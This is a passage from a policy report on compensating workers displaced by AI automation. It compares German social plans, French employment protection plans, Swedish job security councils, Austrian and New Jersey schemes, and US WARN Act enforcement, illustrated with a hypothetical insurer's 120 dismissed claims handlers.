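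3. The two sides try to agree on whether, when and how to make the change. If they can't, either of them can ask the Federal Employment Agency to mediate, and then go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee can propose a compromise but can't forbid the change.
4. They also negotiate a social plan to compensate the staff. If these talks fail, the committee writes the plan itself, and its decision binds the insurer.
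5. The insurer consults the works council again before each dismissal. A dismissal without this consultation is void.

The works council therefore has little power over whether the insurer automates, but a lot over what the insurer pays. An employer that goes ahead without first trying to reach an agreement on the change owes compensation to the people it dismisses as a result.

If the change consists only of staff cuts, the committee can impose a social plan only above certain thresholds. At a site with 250 to 500 employees, the threshold is 15% of the staff or 60 people. At a site of 400, both figures are 60, and the insurer plans 120 dismissals. The Act counts everyone dismissed under the planned change and sets no time window, so spreading the dismissals over a year wouldn't obviously help the insurer avoid an imposed plan. People who agree to leave at the employer's prompting count too.

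These thresholds may not matter for AI. If the claims system amounts to an entirely new way of working, the committee can impose a plan even when fewer than 60 people lose their jobs, as long as the change could harm a large part of the staff. Nobody has to prove that AI caused each dismissal. The two sides could still argue over what counts as "entirely new", especially if the employer introduces the system as an update to software the handlers already use.

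The committee can't impose a social plan on a company in its first four years, though the company still has to consult. The exemption depends on the company's age, not the site's, and it doesn't cover new companies created by a reorganisation, so the insurer couldn't qualify by moving its claims department into a new subsidiary. But a three-year-old start-up that replaced its support staff with AI could refuse to pay for a social plan.

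When the committee writes a plan, it has to consider each worker's losses and job prospects, and the plan must not endanger the company or the remaining jobs. The committee should award nothing to workers who turn down a reasonable job elsewhere in the company, and a job isn't unreasonable just because it requires moving to another town.

The Act contains no payment formula. The usual half a month's pay per year of service would come to $20,000 per handler, about two-fifths of the estimated five-year loss. This would cost the insurer $2.4 million in total, or four months of saved wages. If it dismissed mostly newer staff, with average service of five years, the total would be $1.5 million.

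Paying by length of service fits the evidence that long-serving workers lose more, but it doesn't account for job prospects. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reported on an older survey in which two-thirds of German companies that had concluded a social plan considered the rules inadequate, and a quarter wanted to abolish the duty.

### Transfer companies

Some social plans put part of the money into a transfer company, which employs redundant workers for up to a year while they train and look for work. The worker agrees to end the old job and signs a temporary contract with the transfer company. The Federal Employment Agency pays 60% of the worker's lost net pay, or 67% for a parent, and the old employer often adds to this. The employer has to help meet the conditions for the agency's payments. A legal analysis, *Die betriebliche Mitbestimmung im Zusammenhang mit Transferleistungen*, concludes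 that a works council can use social plan proceedings to make the employer do so.

The share of members who find jobs is a poor measure of how well these companies work, because some would have found work anyway and people who already have an offer have little reason to join. The study of the Austrian steel foundation comes closest to a fair test. The foundation's members did well, but they had also chosen to join.

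An American employer would have no equivalent state payment to supplement. If the hypothetical insurer had to pay 60% of each handler's old salary for a full year, it would spend $36,000 per person and $4.3 million in total, before training costs. A transfer company is therefore a much bigger demand in the US than in Germany, unless the state shares the cost.

### France's employment protection plans

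A French company with 50 or more staff must draw up an employment protection plan if it intends to dismiss at least ten people for economic reasons within 30 days, according to the Ministère du Travail's *Les plans de sauvegarde de l’emploi* (2023). The insurer would need a plan even if it dismissed only ten handlers a month. French law accepts technological change as an economic reason for dismissal, but the employer must first try to retrain people or find them other posts in the company or its group.

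The French plan explains how the employer will limit dismissals, choose whom to dismiss and help those workers find jobs. The employer can negotiate it with unions that won at least half the union vote in the last workplace election, or write it alone. The regional labour administration has 15 days to rule on a negotiated plan, which it checks less closely, and 21 days to rule on one the employer wrote alone. The company can't carry out the dismissals without approval but can apply again after a refusal, according to *Le plan de sauvegarde de l'emploi (PSE)*, a guide from one regional office, DREETS Pays de la Loire.

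Workers who dispute that the company needs to cut the jobs have to go to the ordinary courts, because officials don't decide that question. Lawyers told an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that officials also can't reject a plan because of how the company used public subsidies.

The employer must also consult its staff committee for two months if it is cutting fewer than 100 jobs, three months for 100 to 249, and four months for 250 or more. With 120 cuts, the insurer would need about three and a half months for consultation and approval before it could send the first dismissal letter. If the AI system were already settling the claims, the insurer would pay $2.1 million in wages during that time for very little work.

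Companies with 1,000 or more staff have to offer redeployment leave, which is paid time to retrain and look for work with an adviser's help. Smaller companies offer a similar contract run by the state. The larger companies may also have to help the local area if their layoffs hit it hard. They do this by signing a "revitalisation" agreement with the state and funding local projects, according to the Direction Départementale de l'Emploi, du Travail et des Solidarités, a local labour office. This money can help people who get no severance, such as a school-leaver who would have applied for a claims job.

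The table compares the rules for the hypothetical insurer.

| | EU directive | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 dismissed at once | covered | covered | covered |
| Ten dismissed a month | depends on the country | covered if part of one plan | covered |
| Minimum wait | 30 days after notifying the authority | no fixed period for the talks | about three and a half months |
| If talks fail | employer can go ahead | committee sets the compensation | employer writes a plan for officials to approve |

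### What happened to French workers

*10 ans après la loi sur la sécurisation de l'emploi* (2023), a review by the French labour ministry's employment directorate (DGEFP), uses companies' own reports on plans approved between 2018 and 2021. On average, companies dismissed 63% of the affected workers, while 25% left voluntarily and 12% moved to another job in the company or its group. The head of the ministry's statistics service told parliament that companies had filled in only 40% of these reports properly, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2025). After correcting for this, his staff put voluntary departures at 27% and internal moves at 9%, with dismissals unchanged.

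Large companies dismissed a far smaller share of affected workers. In those with at least 1,000 staff, 45% left voluntarily and 16% moved to other jobs within the company. At those rates, 54 of the 120 handlers would volunteer to leave, 19 would move to other posts and the insurer would dismiss 47. Many of the volunteers would probably be close to retirement, since people aged 57 or over made up a third of French volunteers but only 15% of those dismissed.

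About 54% of the people who left took a course or had their work experience certified. The share was 61% under negotiated plans and 42% under plans that employers wrote alone. Bargaining may explain some of the gap, but large companies sign more agreements and may also have bigger training budgets. Where a plan included redeployment leave, 71% took it. Only 6% received the French counterpart of wage insurance, a top-up for people who take a lower-paid job.

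None of these figures show whether people found good jobs. The final report of the Assemblée nationale's inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (2025), calls for better access to data on what happens to workers afterwards. Germany's law on social plans already applied to the closures that Hanushek and colleagues studied, yet a minority of workers still had catastrophic losses. A social plan can soften such a loss with cash without getting the person back into steady work.

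### Delays, lawsuits and cost

About 60% of French consultations finished within the legal limit between 2014 and 2022. Of those that overran, half were at least three weeks late and a tenth were at least nine weeks late. Negotiated plans overran more often, and in half of the late cases the employer and unions had agreed on a procedure for the talks beforehand. DGEFP suggests that many of the delays happened because both sides wanted more time to negotiate.

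Lawsuits used to be a bigger problem. In 2011 unions and staff representatives challenged about 20% of plans in the civil courts, which upheld at least part of the challenge in 60% of the cases they decided. A first ruling took 11 months on average. A 2013 reform introduced official approval, moved these disputes to the administrative courts and gave the lower courts three months to rule. In 2015 only 7% of decisions led to a challenge, and the courts ultimately annulled 11 out of 771. These counts leave out individual workers' claims that their employer had no valid economic reason to dismiss them.

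Courts annul the approval of negotiated plans less often than that of plans employers write alone. Among solvent companies, judges had annulled the approval of eight out of 2,690 negotiated plans, against 41 out of 1,309 employer-written ones. Unions presumably sign the better plans, so negotiation doesn't explain the whole difference. The most common reason for annulment was the way employers had grouped jobs and ranked people for dismissal. A similar dispute could easily arise at the insurer if it treated motor-claims and home-claims handlers as separate groups and cut jobs in only one.

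The total cost of these plans is harder to establish. The parliamentary inquiry puts the cost of the support measures in the tyre maker Michelin's plan for closing two factories at €400 million. About 1,250 people worked there, so that is roughly €320,000 per worker. Michelin is a large, financially strong company that was closing whole sites under intense public scrutiny, so its plan is a poor guide to what an ordinary employer would pay.

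The rules haven't stopped large layoffs. Officials approved 565 plans in 2024, covering 55,084 job losses, up from 300 plans and 23,125 job losses in 2022, according to figures published by the Assemblée nationale. Some employers instead agree with their unions on a programme of voluntary departures, which since 2018 has not required an employment protection plan. DGEFP thinks this partly explains why the share of plans that ended in a union agreement fell from 75% in 2018 to 63% in 2022. The inquiry found that the shift to these programmes was widely acknowledged but hard to measure.

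### Do works councils hold back new technology?

A works council might use its powers to keep machines out. Findeisen and colleagues looked for this in German workplaces that installed their first industrial robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each production worker there with a similar worker in the same industry whose workplace had no robots, and compared only workplaces with the same works council status. They then measured how much difference a council made:

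$$\delta = (\Delta Y^{C}_{R} - \Delta Y^{C}_{0}) - (\Delta Y^{N}_{R} - \Delta Y^{N}_{0})$$

$\Delta Y$ is the change in an outcome, such as the chance of still working for the same employer. $C$ means a workplace with a works council and $N$ one without. $R$ means robots arrived and $0$ means they did not. Each bracket is the effect of robots, and $\delta$ is how much a works council changes that effect.

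Workers in automating workplaces with a council were about four percentage points more likely to stay with their employer than their matches were. Robots brought no such gain where there was no council. Councils made the most difference to older workers, raising their chance of having any job by two percentage points. Workers in routine manual jobs also earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because they avoided pay cuts. The effect on retention appeared only where employers could easily find new staff, because employers elsewhere had their own reasons to keep people.

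Workplaces with councils were as likely to adopt robots as those without, and used as many per worker. They also trained a larger share of their staff, and the gap grew from five percentage points before the robots to nearly 15 around their arrival, then fell back to seven. After the robots arrived, productivity was about 30% higher in workplaces with councils, while the gap beforehand was smaller and statistically uncertain. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils discourage employers from adopting robots that displace many people but save little money.

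The training and productivity results are the weaker part of the study. They come from comparing fewer than 300 workplaces, and those with councils may simply have better managers. The retention results rest on 17,721 workers, but in only 718 workplaces. The study calculates its margins of error by matched pairs of workers, although everyone in a workplace gets the robots together, so the estimates may look more precise than they are. Plants with councils also hired fewer new people around the time of adoption.

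Factory robots are also easier to notice in advance than office software. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 440 German companies with works councils. The share using AI in regular operations had risen from 50% to 62% in a year, so councils were not keeping it out. Among companies that reported productivity gains from AI, 40% had used them to cut staff, while 82% had used them to improve products or reduce errors. The survey included no companies without councils, so it can't show whether those companies cut more staff.

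A council doesn't always have a say in new technology. Only 53% of the councils took part in introducing it, and 35% in planning it, when they could still influence how many jobs it would replace. In 28% of cases, the council and management disagreed over what counted as AI. The OECD notes that German unions and employers' organisations often lack expertise in AI.

Formal agreements on AI are still uncommon but spreading quickly. The number of companies with one rose from four in the 2024 survey to 31 in 2025. Among the 160 companies that answered both times, it rose from two to 12, so the increase doesn't just reflect a different sample. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for employers, recommends that agreements cover categories of use instead of named systems, because companies often replace their tools.

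German councils gain further bargaining power because an employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from the conciliation committee, before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. A claims system that records how each handler decides a case would probably qualify. The council could therefore raise the question of jobs before the insurer starts a trial, long before a social plan is due.

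EU rules may change too. In December 2025 the European Commission began consulting unions and employers on a possible Quality Jobs Act. The topics include AI at work and how employers handle restructuring.

### Bargaining without a works council

The 120 American handlers probably have no union or works council, so merely requiring the insurer to negotiate would let it choose which employees to negotiate with. Federal labour law also gives states little room to order private employers to bargain. It would be legally safer for a state to set minimum terms that every employer must meet.

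The law could make the package of notice, cash, training and wage insurance the default, and let the insurer and its handlers agree on a different one. Handlers without a union could elect representatives to negotiate and approve any change in a secret ballot. France's fixed consultation periods are a good model for the timetable. If the two sides reached no agreement within 90 days, the default would apply, so the insurer would gain nothing by stalling. The 90 days could overlap with the notice period, so negotiation wouldn't have to delay the system.

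This would give both sides something to trade. If the insurer found other posts for 20 of the handlers, it would save about $200,000 of the support money in the default package, and it could agree to share that among the other 100, at $2,000 each. The handlers might prefer to spend it on longer wage insurance for the oldest of them.

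## Choosing between single-employer and shared funding

The hypothetical insurer can afford a package of about $3 million. A ten-person firm that replaces eight people with the same AI system may not have the money to support them, and a bankrupt employer won't. A shared fund, which many employers pay into, can support those workers too. But an employer has less reason to avoid layoffs when other firms share the cost.

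Suppose every employer paid a flat levy of 0.3% of its payroll. The insurer, with a payroll of $24 million, would owe $72,000 a year. Dismissing the 120 handlers would cut its payroll to $16.8 million and its levy to $50,400, so it would pay $21,600 less a year while the fund supported the handlers. A layoff tax would instead increase what the insurer owed when it dismissed them.

### Sweden's job security councils

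Swedish employers and unions have run shared funds, called job security councils, since the 1970s. They intended the councils to supplement the public employment service temporarily, but kept them after coming to consider the public help inadequate. About fifteen councils now cover most of the labour market, according to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the main organisation of private employers. The two largest in the private sector are TRR, for white-collar staff, and TSL, for blue-collar workers.

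In 2026, member companies of the Confederation pay TRR 0.40% of white-collar pay, and non-members that have signed the agreement pay 0.80%. TSL's main rate for members is 0.34%. The state refunds 0.15 percentage points of each rate, according to *Avgifter och premier för år 2026* (2026), a circular from Livsmedelsföretagen, which represents food industry employers. Employers and unions count the fee as part of negotiated wage increases, so employers don't bear the whole cost, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, a case study by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

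The councils help people who are made redundant, so nobody has to decide whether AI was responsible. An adviser helps each person list their skills, work out which jobs are realistic, write applications and practise interviews. Help can start during the notice period. One woman who lost her job at 45 told Government Executive (2017), a US magazine, that her adviser had offered money for courses and reassured her whenever she doubted she would work again. White-collar staff aged 40 or over can also get a supplement that raises their unemployment benefits to 70% of former pay for up to 130 days.

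TSL's rules protect workers who have recently changed employers or whose employer is insolvent. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) reports that workers qualify for TSL's help after 12 consecutive months with one or more participating employers, so moving between those employers doesn't end the cover. The employer and union normally apply together for everyone in a layoff, but the union can apply alone if the employer goes bankrupt. Coverage still has gaps, as about half of all blue-collar workers who received notice in the years Andersson studied did not get counselling from TSL.

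### Whether the councils help

TRR and TSL each reported that 90% of the people who completed their programmes in 2022 had found a "solution", which could be a temporary job, a long course or a new business as well as permanent work. The figure doesn't show how many would have found one without the programmes. In Andersson's sample, which included people who got no help from TSL, 93% eventually found a new job.

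Andersson measured the effect of the counselling by comparing workers in mass layoffs who just met the 12-month service requirement with workers who fell just short. Counselling had no clear effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or what they earned over the next two years. But it seemed to lead to steadier work, raising by about 43 percentage points the chance that the next job lasted at least 18 months.

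Neither finding is precise. The true effect on becoming unemployed could be anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 37, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. The gain in job length could be as small as 13 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when Andersson included people right at the cutoff. The study also covers only workers with about a year's service, many of whom lost their jobs in the financial crisis. A claims handler who hasn't looked for work in eight years may need an adviser more than they did. On this evidence, a drafter can copy the councils' funding and early start but shouldn't promise their placement rates.

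### Study support that anyone can claim

In October 2022 Sweden added public money for experienced workers who want to retrain, as part of a deal that gave employers more freedom over whom to dismiss. The state pays up to 80% of a person's former wages, within a weekly limit, for about a year of full-time study, or longer for people over 40. Applicants must be between 27 and 62 and have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years (Seim and Fredriksson 2024), but they don't need to have lost a job. The councils give an opinion on whether the course would help.

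The scheme started slowly. By the end of 2024, 68,900 people had applied, and CSN, the agency that runs it, had approved only 23% of the applications it had decided. In *Omställningsstudiestödet*, Hjortsberg (2025) blames long delays on rushed preparation, complex rules and many ineligible applicants, and considers it too early to judge long-term effects. According to CSN's *Studiestödet 2025* (2026), the number of recipients rose by 68% to 20,900 in 2025, and CSN paid out 2.3 billion kronor. Even then, CSN spent less than half of the money set aside for grants.

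*Improve the student finance for transition and retraining program*, a summary from the Swedish research institute SNS, reports that the people who most needed to change careers were not the main users in the program's first two application rounds. Well-educated people applied more and sooner, so CSN's first-come, first-served rule favoured them. People in the occupations most at risk from AI applied less. The program also paid for some courses that people would have taken without it. A shared fund for displaced workers could avoid much of this by reserving study money for people with notice of dismissal and giving them months to claim it.

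### Austria's foundations and portable accounts

Steel companies paid into the Austrian steel foundation that Winter-Ebmer examined, workers who kept their jobs gave up a small part of their wages to help fund it, and the state paid unemployment benefits to members while they studied, in some cases for years. Austria now has many such labour foundations. A large company can set up its own, while regional foundations and foundations for insolvent firms serve people whose employers couldn't.

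For jobs that began in 2003 or later, Austria also replaced the severance that employers owed on dismissal with an account that workers keep when they change jobs. Employers pay 1.53% of each worker's wages into the account. Under the old system, workers who resigned usually lost their severance, so they had a reason to stay at a failing company until they were dismissed. *Job Mobility and Creative Destruction* (Kettemann, Kramarz and Zweimüller, 2017) found that the change made workers more likely to move to other employers.

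A portable account would let a claims handler leave as soon as the insurer announced its AI system, without losing any money. Widespread layoffs from automation wouldn't deplete the account, because each worker has a separate balance. But it would hold only about $7,300 after eight years at $60,000, before investment returns, whereas the old Austrian rules would have given the handler three months' pay, or $15,000. The insurer would pay $367,000 a year for its 400 staff whether or not it dismissed anyone, so the account gives the insurer no reason to keep them.

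### Contributions that rise with layoffs

US states try to preserve that reason within a shared fund by applying experience rating to unemployment insurance contributions. Under one common method, in simplified form, an employer's rate is

$$t = \min\left(\frac{B}{P},\ t_{\max}\right)$$

where $B$ is the benefits its former workers drew over the past three years, $P$ is its taxable payroll over the same years, and $t_{\max}$ is the highest rate the state charges.

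If the 120 handlers draw $1.8 million in benefits, the insurer should repay that amount over three years. But some states tax only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, the lowest limit federal rules allow. In those states, the insurer's taxable payroll for its 280 remaining staff would be just under $2 million a year, and full repayment would require a tax rate of about 31%. With a top rate of 5.4%, the insurer would repay about $318,000, less than a fifth of the cost, and other employers would cover the rest. An employer already at the top rate could dismiss more people at no extra charge.

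A higher limit on taxable pay solves much of this. Washington State taxes more than $70,000 of each worker's pay. If a state taxed the handlers' colleagues on their full $60,000, the insurer could repay everything over three years at a rate of 3.6%, which is below the same cap. Spreading the charge over several years also helps employers that are short of cash when they lay off workers.

### Public funds in Europe and New Jersey

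The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund shares costs between countries. After a large layoff, a national government can apply for EU money to pay for training, job-search help and allowances, but it must cover part of the cost. Since 2021 the cause of the layoff hasn't mattered, so job losses from AI can qualify. But a case normally needs at least 200 job losses, and the hypothetical insurer has only 120. The fund helped fewer than 200,000 people between 2007 and 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year across the EU. Governments apply after workers have lost their jobs, so the help comes late. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the fund help people at risk of dismissal while their company is still restructuring.

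New Jersey's A 5316, introduced on 23 June 2026, would create a fund specifically for workers displaced by AI. The text of the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) provides three kinds of help:

- up to 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits for people in approved training
- half the gap between old and new pay for up to a year, with a limit of $400 a week, for people who take a new job within 26 weeks
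- training grants of up to $6,000 a year for two years.

A handler who took a job paying $9,600 less would receive $4,800 in wage insurance. Someone who trained for the full extra 26 weeks could draw about $15,000 if benefits replaced half of the old salary. Workers could prove fairly easily that AI caused their job loss, since officials would presume it did if the employer had, in the previous two years, installed a system that did substantially the same work.

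The insurer would pay for almost none of this. The bill's "AI displacement account" would receive any fines for late notice and 15% of the revenue of an existing state workforce fund. To free up that 15%, the bill cuts the fund's share for displaced workers in general from 25% to 12% and a discretionary share from 5% to 3%. Much of the help for people who lose jobs to AI would therefore come from money that would otherwise help people who lose jobs for other reasons. The extra benefits wouldn't raise the employer's unemployment insurance rate either. An employer with at least 100 staff would have to notify the state 90 days before installing a system that it expects to affect 25 or more jobs. If the insurer gave no notice, it would owe $3,000 per handler, or $360,000 in total.

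New Jersey's existing layoff law would still apply. In a mass layoff, it requires large employers to pay workers a week's wages for each year of service, or about $9,200 for a handler with eight years. The state would thus combine employer severance with support from a shared fund, though the fund has no new source of money.

A separate New Jersey bill, S 1840, would charge the companies that make AI instead of those that use it. BillTrack50's *New Jersey Responsible AI Advancement and Workforce Protection Act* describes a 5% assessment on AI companies' revenues, partly to pay for retraining. Like Wyden's proposed tax on data centres, the assessment would give the insurer no reason to keep its handlers.

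As of August, FastDemocracy's *A 5316* (2026) listed no action on that bill after its referral to an Assembly committee, and LegiScan's *NJ S1840* (2026) showed the other bill still in the Senate Labor Committee. *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (Bergeron, 2026) reports that Senator Andrew Zwicker was promoting S 4458, the Senate version of A 5316, in late September.

### How many firms must pay in

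At 0.3% of payroll, the insurer would need about 42 years to contribute the cost of its own $3 million package. A shared fund can pay sooner only if many firms contribute for each one that automates. If all firms were the same size as the insurer, the necessary levy would be

$$r = \frac{a\,C}{W}$$

where $a$ is the share of firms that automate in a given year, $C$ is the cost of supporting one firm's displaced workers, and $W$ is a firm's annual payroll. The package includes $1.8 million in wages during the notice period. The employer should pay that part, because it gets the handlers' work in return. This leaves $1.2 million for the fund.

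| Firms automating in a year | Levy for the full $3 million | Levy for $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 42 | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 17 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 6.25% | 2.5% |
| All | 12.5% | 5% |

In the last row, sharing spreads no costs between firms, because each firm pays for exactly its own workers. The table leaves out administrative costs and the fall in payroll after each layoff, so the real rates would be somewhat higher.

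Sharing the cost of ordinary layoffs is much cheaper. The 3.3 million long-serving Americans who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 come to about 0.7% of workers a year. At the insurer's pay levels, a levy of about 0.11% would provide $10,000 for each of them. A fund for every displaced worker, whatever the cause, is therefore affordable at current rates of job loss. Automation would threaten the fund only if it raised those rates several times over.

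### When many firms automate together

Insurance works best when the people who pay in don't all need to claim at once, but AI may cause many of them to claim together. Insurance companies, for example, handle similar claims and can buy the same software, so a system that can replace claims handlers at one company can probably replace them at most of the others. A fund that covered only insurers could fail within a year or two. A fund for the whole economy is safer because hospitals and builders would also contribute, but a general-purpose AI system could affect many industries at the same time.

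The Swedish councils have survived sudden surges in demand. TRR supported about 30,000 people in one year of the 1990s crisis and about 25,000 a year for four years around the financial crisis. In spring 2020 applications to TRR doubled, according to Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022). The Confederation reports that results held up in the recessions of the 2000s, though people took somewhat longer to find work. But employers started hiring again after these recessions, and they have less reason to refill posts that AI has taken over.

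AI has not yet tested the councils in the same way. TRR's *AI:s påverkan på uppsägningar av tjänstemän under 2023–2025* (2026) examined about 50,000 white-collar workers who had lost their jobs. The number joining TRR each year rose from 13,700 to 18,900, but the share from the most AI-exposed occupations fell from 60% to 58%. Workers from those occupations found new jobs about as quickly as others. TRR attributes the rise mainly to a weak economy, although its advisers had seen employers use AI to replace some medical secretaries and customer service staff. The data end in 2025, before the large increase in layoffs that US employers attributed to AI.

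A reserve would delay a shortfall. If a fund collected 0.3% for five years without paying any claims, it would hold $360,000 for each member firm of the insurer's size. It could then pay $1.2 million per firm to support workers if 30% of its members needed it at once, but not if half did.

New Jersey's bill would let officials cut support when money runs short. They would pay unemployment benefits first, then wage insurance, then training grants. If the balance fell below 20% of annual obligations, they could reduce new wage insurance payments and training grants by up to 20%, or stop new wage insurance awards for up to 90 days. Workers laid off late in a wave of job losses would then get less than those laid off early. They would probably also need more, since SNS's *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023) concludes that job losses tend to do most harm when a layoff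 is large relative to the local labour market.

Borrowing would be fairer to them. State unemployment funds in the US can already borrow from the federal government when they run out of money. A transition fund could similarly be allowed to borrow from the state and repay the loan through a higher levy once layoffs slowed.

### A shared fund with a charge for each dismissal

A mixed design could keep most of the protection of a shared fund and some of the incentive of single-employer funding. The employer would pay wages during the notice period and a fixed charge, say $5,000, for every worker it dismissed in a large layoff. The fund would pay for the rest of the support, and would cover the full amount when an employer was insolvent or too small to pay the charge.

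The hypothetical insurer would pay a charge of $600,000, half of the $1.2 million in support. It could spread this over three years, as under experience rating, but the total would not be capped. A 0.3% levy would then let the fund provide support if one firm in eight automated each year, instead of one in 17, as long as the firms could pay their charges.

The insurer would still pass half of the support cost to others, and $5,000 is only a third of the unemployment benefits a dismissed handler might draw. A higher charge would give employers more reason to retrain people but could push weaker firms into insolvency, leaving the fund to pay their bills too. A firm already close to failing has little to lose, so a charge of any size would have little influence on it.

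The levy also depends on payroll, which shrinks as firms automate. If every member cut its wage bill by 30%, as the insurer does, the same rate would raise 30% less. The fund would need the power to raise its rate without a new law. It would also need legal protection for its reserves, because a legislature facing a budget shortfall might otherwise spend them in years with few claims.

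## Enforcing the obligation

The hypothetical insurer could dismiss its 120 handlers without warning, pay them nothing and wait to see whether anyone objects. The WARN Act's history suggests that this would often work. Congress gave no agency the job of enforcing the Act, so workers and local governments have to sue in federal court. The US Department of Labor only writes and explains the regulations.

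### How often employers gave notice

GAO has twice compared layoffs with the notices that employers sent to state officials. Morra (1993) presented the first audit to a Senate subcommittee in *Dislocated Workers*. GAO took a federal list of closures and layoffs in 11 states in 1990, removed those the Act didn't seem to cover, and searched state files for notices of the rest. Of the 149 closures that the Act appeared to cover, 54% had no notice on file. In a separate national sample of 397 notices, 29% gave workers less than the required 60 days.

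The second audit, GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), covered the whole country. It counted 8,350 closures and mass layoffs in 2001, of which 1,974, or 24%, appeared to require notice. About half of the rest fell under the rule that exempts most layoffs of less than a third of a site's staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the 1,974 with the notices that states had received. It found notices for 717, or 36%, including 46% of the closures and 26% of the layoffs.

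Some of those notices were late. In a sample of all the notices, 68% were dated at least 60 days before the layoff and 7% came after it. If employers covered by the Act were as punctual as the others, only about a quarter of covered events had full notice.

True compliance was probably somewhat better. The Bureau matched records by employer name and state, so a notice that a parent company filed under its own name could look missing. It had also promised employers confidentiality, which prevented GAO from asking them whether an exemption applied. Some employers without a notice weren't trying to evade the law. Employers told GAO they found it hard to tell when the Act applied. States received 5,349 notices, far more than the number of covered events, which suggests that many employers gave notice when they didn't have to.

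More recently, Malik and Rabier used surveys of workers to estimate that state notice laws raised the share of displaced workers who received any written notice by about three percentage points. The increase was largest where the law covered smaller firms. The states' penalties are too similar for the study to show whether tougher penalties would have had a larger effect.

### Why few workers sue

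By December 1992, nearly four years after the Act took effect, GAO knew of only 66 lawsuits. In 1990 alone, about 80 closures in the 11 states went ahead without a notice on file.

Awards are small because a worker can win at most 60 days' pay and benefits. Courts disagree about which days count. When GAO reviewed the cases, one federal appeals court counted all 60 days, while the others that had ruled counted only the working days, about 42. If the Act covered the insurer, a handler could win $13,800 under the first reading and $9,700 under the second. The lower amount is about what the insurer would have paid the handler during 60 days' notice.

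A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn about $3,200 from one handler's case, but nearly $390,000 if all 120 handlers sued together. Many US employment contracts prevent joint suits with arbitration clauses, which require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 2018. Few lawyers would want to take the handlers' cases individually for $3,200.

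Employers can also ask workers to sign away their claims in return for severance, and courts have upheld these releases. A worker may be right to take the severance rather than wait for an uncertain award. But if the employer relies on releases instead of giving advance notice, the state gets no warning either, so it can't send advisers before people leave.

Workers also struggle to tell whether they have a case. The Act adds together layoffs within a 90-day period, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. Someone dismissed in a group of 20 would need to know how many colleagues lost their jobs in that period, and why. Lawyers told GAO that some employers time layoffs to stay below the thresholds. Newer laws can be just as confusing. Bloomberg Government's *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* quotes an employment lawyer who describes the layoff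 threshold in Ohio's new law as contradictory.

Local governments have even less reason to sue. They can win at most $30,000 ($500 a day for 60 days), and officials told GAO they feared that suing would make them look hostile to business.

A federal bill would remove some of these obstacles. Three House members introduced the Fair Warning Act in October 2025 (GovInfo, *Fair Warning Act of 2025*, 2025). It would require 90 days' notice and apply to layoffs of as few as ten people at a site, according to the law firm blog Law and the Workplace (*Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN*, 2026). The bill would also add extra damages of 30 days' pay, limit releases of legal claims and arbitration agreements, and set a four-year deadline for suing, according to the bill-tracking site LegisTrack.

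Drafters of a state law can set a clear deadline, define a day's pay, and make the required support payable whether or not the worker signs a release. They can't ban arbitration clauses, because federal law protects them, but those clauses don't bind a public agency that brings its own case.

### Choosing an enforcer

In *Dislocated Workers* (1993), GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the Department of Labor enforce the Act, but Congress never acted on the suggestion, according to the report's web page. A state that writes a transition obligation could choose among several enforcers.

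| Enforcer | What it can see | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, through the courts | their own notice and pay, but few company records until they sue | little public money, but arbitration clauses and releases can block a case |
| Labour department | payroll reports, benefit claims and, if the law allows, company books | permanent staff, whose number depends on the budget |
| Attorney general | documents and testimony that the law lets it demand | lawyers' time, so it will probably take only a few large cases |
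| Union or works council | the plan and the work itself, often before any dismissal | little public money, but most US workplaces have neither |
| Body that approves plans | the employer's plan before any dismissal | staff to read every plan, and delays for honest employers |

California has estimated some of these costs. An earlier version of SB 951, its bill on AI layoffs, would have let the state's Labor Commissioner investigate employers, examine their books and issue citations. The department responsible expected to spend more than $300,000 a year on staff for this, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June 2026 analysis. That might pay for two or three employees in a state of about 39 million people. A second department expected to spend $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year after that to receive and publish notices, but not to find employers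 who sent none.

The $300,000 estimate may be too low, since the department was still reviewing the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) estimates that SB 947, a broader bill on automated dismissal and discipline, would likely cost at least millions of dollars a year. The digests on CalMatters show that the Labor Commissioner's new powers were removed from SB 951 before it passed, so Californians who get no notice still have to sue.

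Requiring advance approval, as France does, would catch a missing notice before anyone lost a job. The workload might be manageable, since the 1,974 covered events in 2001 come to about 40 per state, although dropping the one-third rule could have added up to 3,210 more. The bigger drawback is that waiting for approval would delay employers who have done nothing wrong.

A labour department is the best choice to lead enforcement, because it already holds payroll and benefit records and can act without a worker hiring a lawyer. The insurer could file its plan and proof of notice with the department, which would check a sample of plans instead of approving each one. Workers should keep the right to sue, since a future government could cut the department's staff or tell it to ignore violations. A union or elected staff representatives should get a copy of the plan, because they are the most likely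 to notice if it is false.

### Testing Minnesota's penalties

SF 4576, the Minnesota bill that would have required 90 days' notice and retraining, gave enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and attorney general. An employer that failed to give notice would have owed each worker up to 90 days' back pay and benefits. It could also have faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. An employer that cares only about money will comply if

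$$p\,F > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that someone catches the employer and makes it pay, $F$ is the total it then pays, and $C$ is what compliance would have cost.

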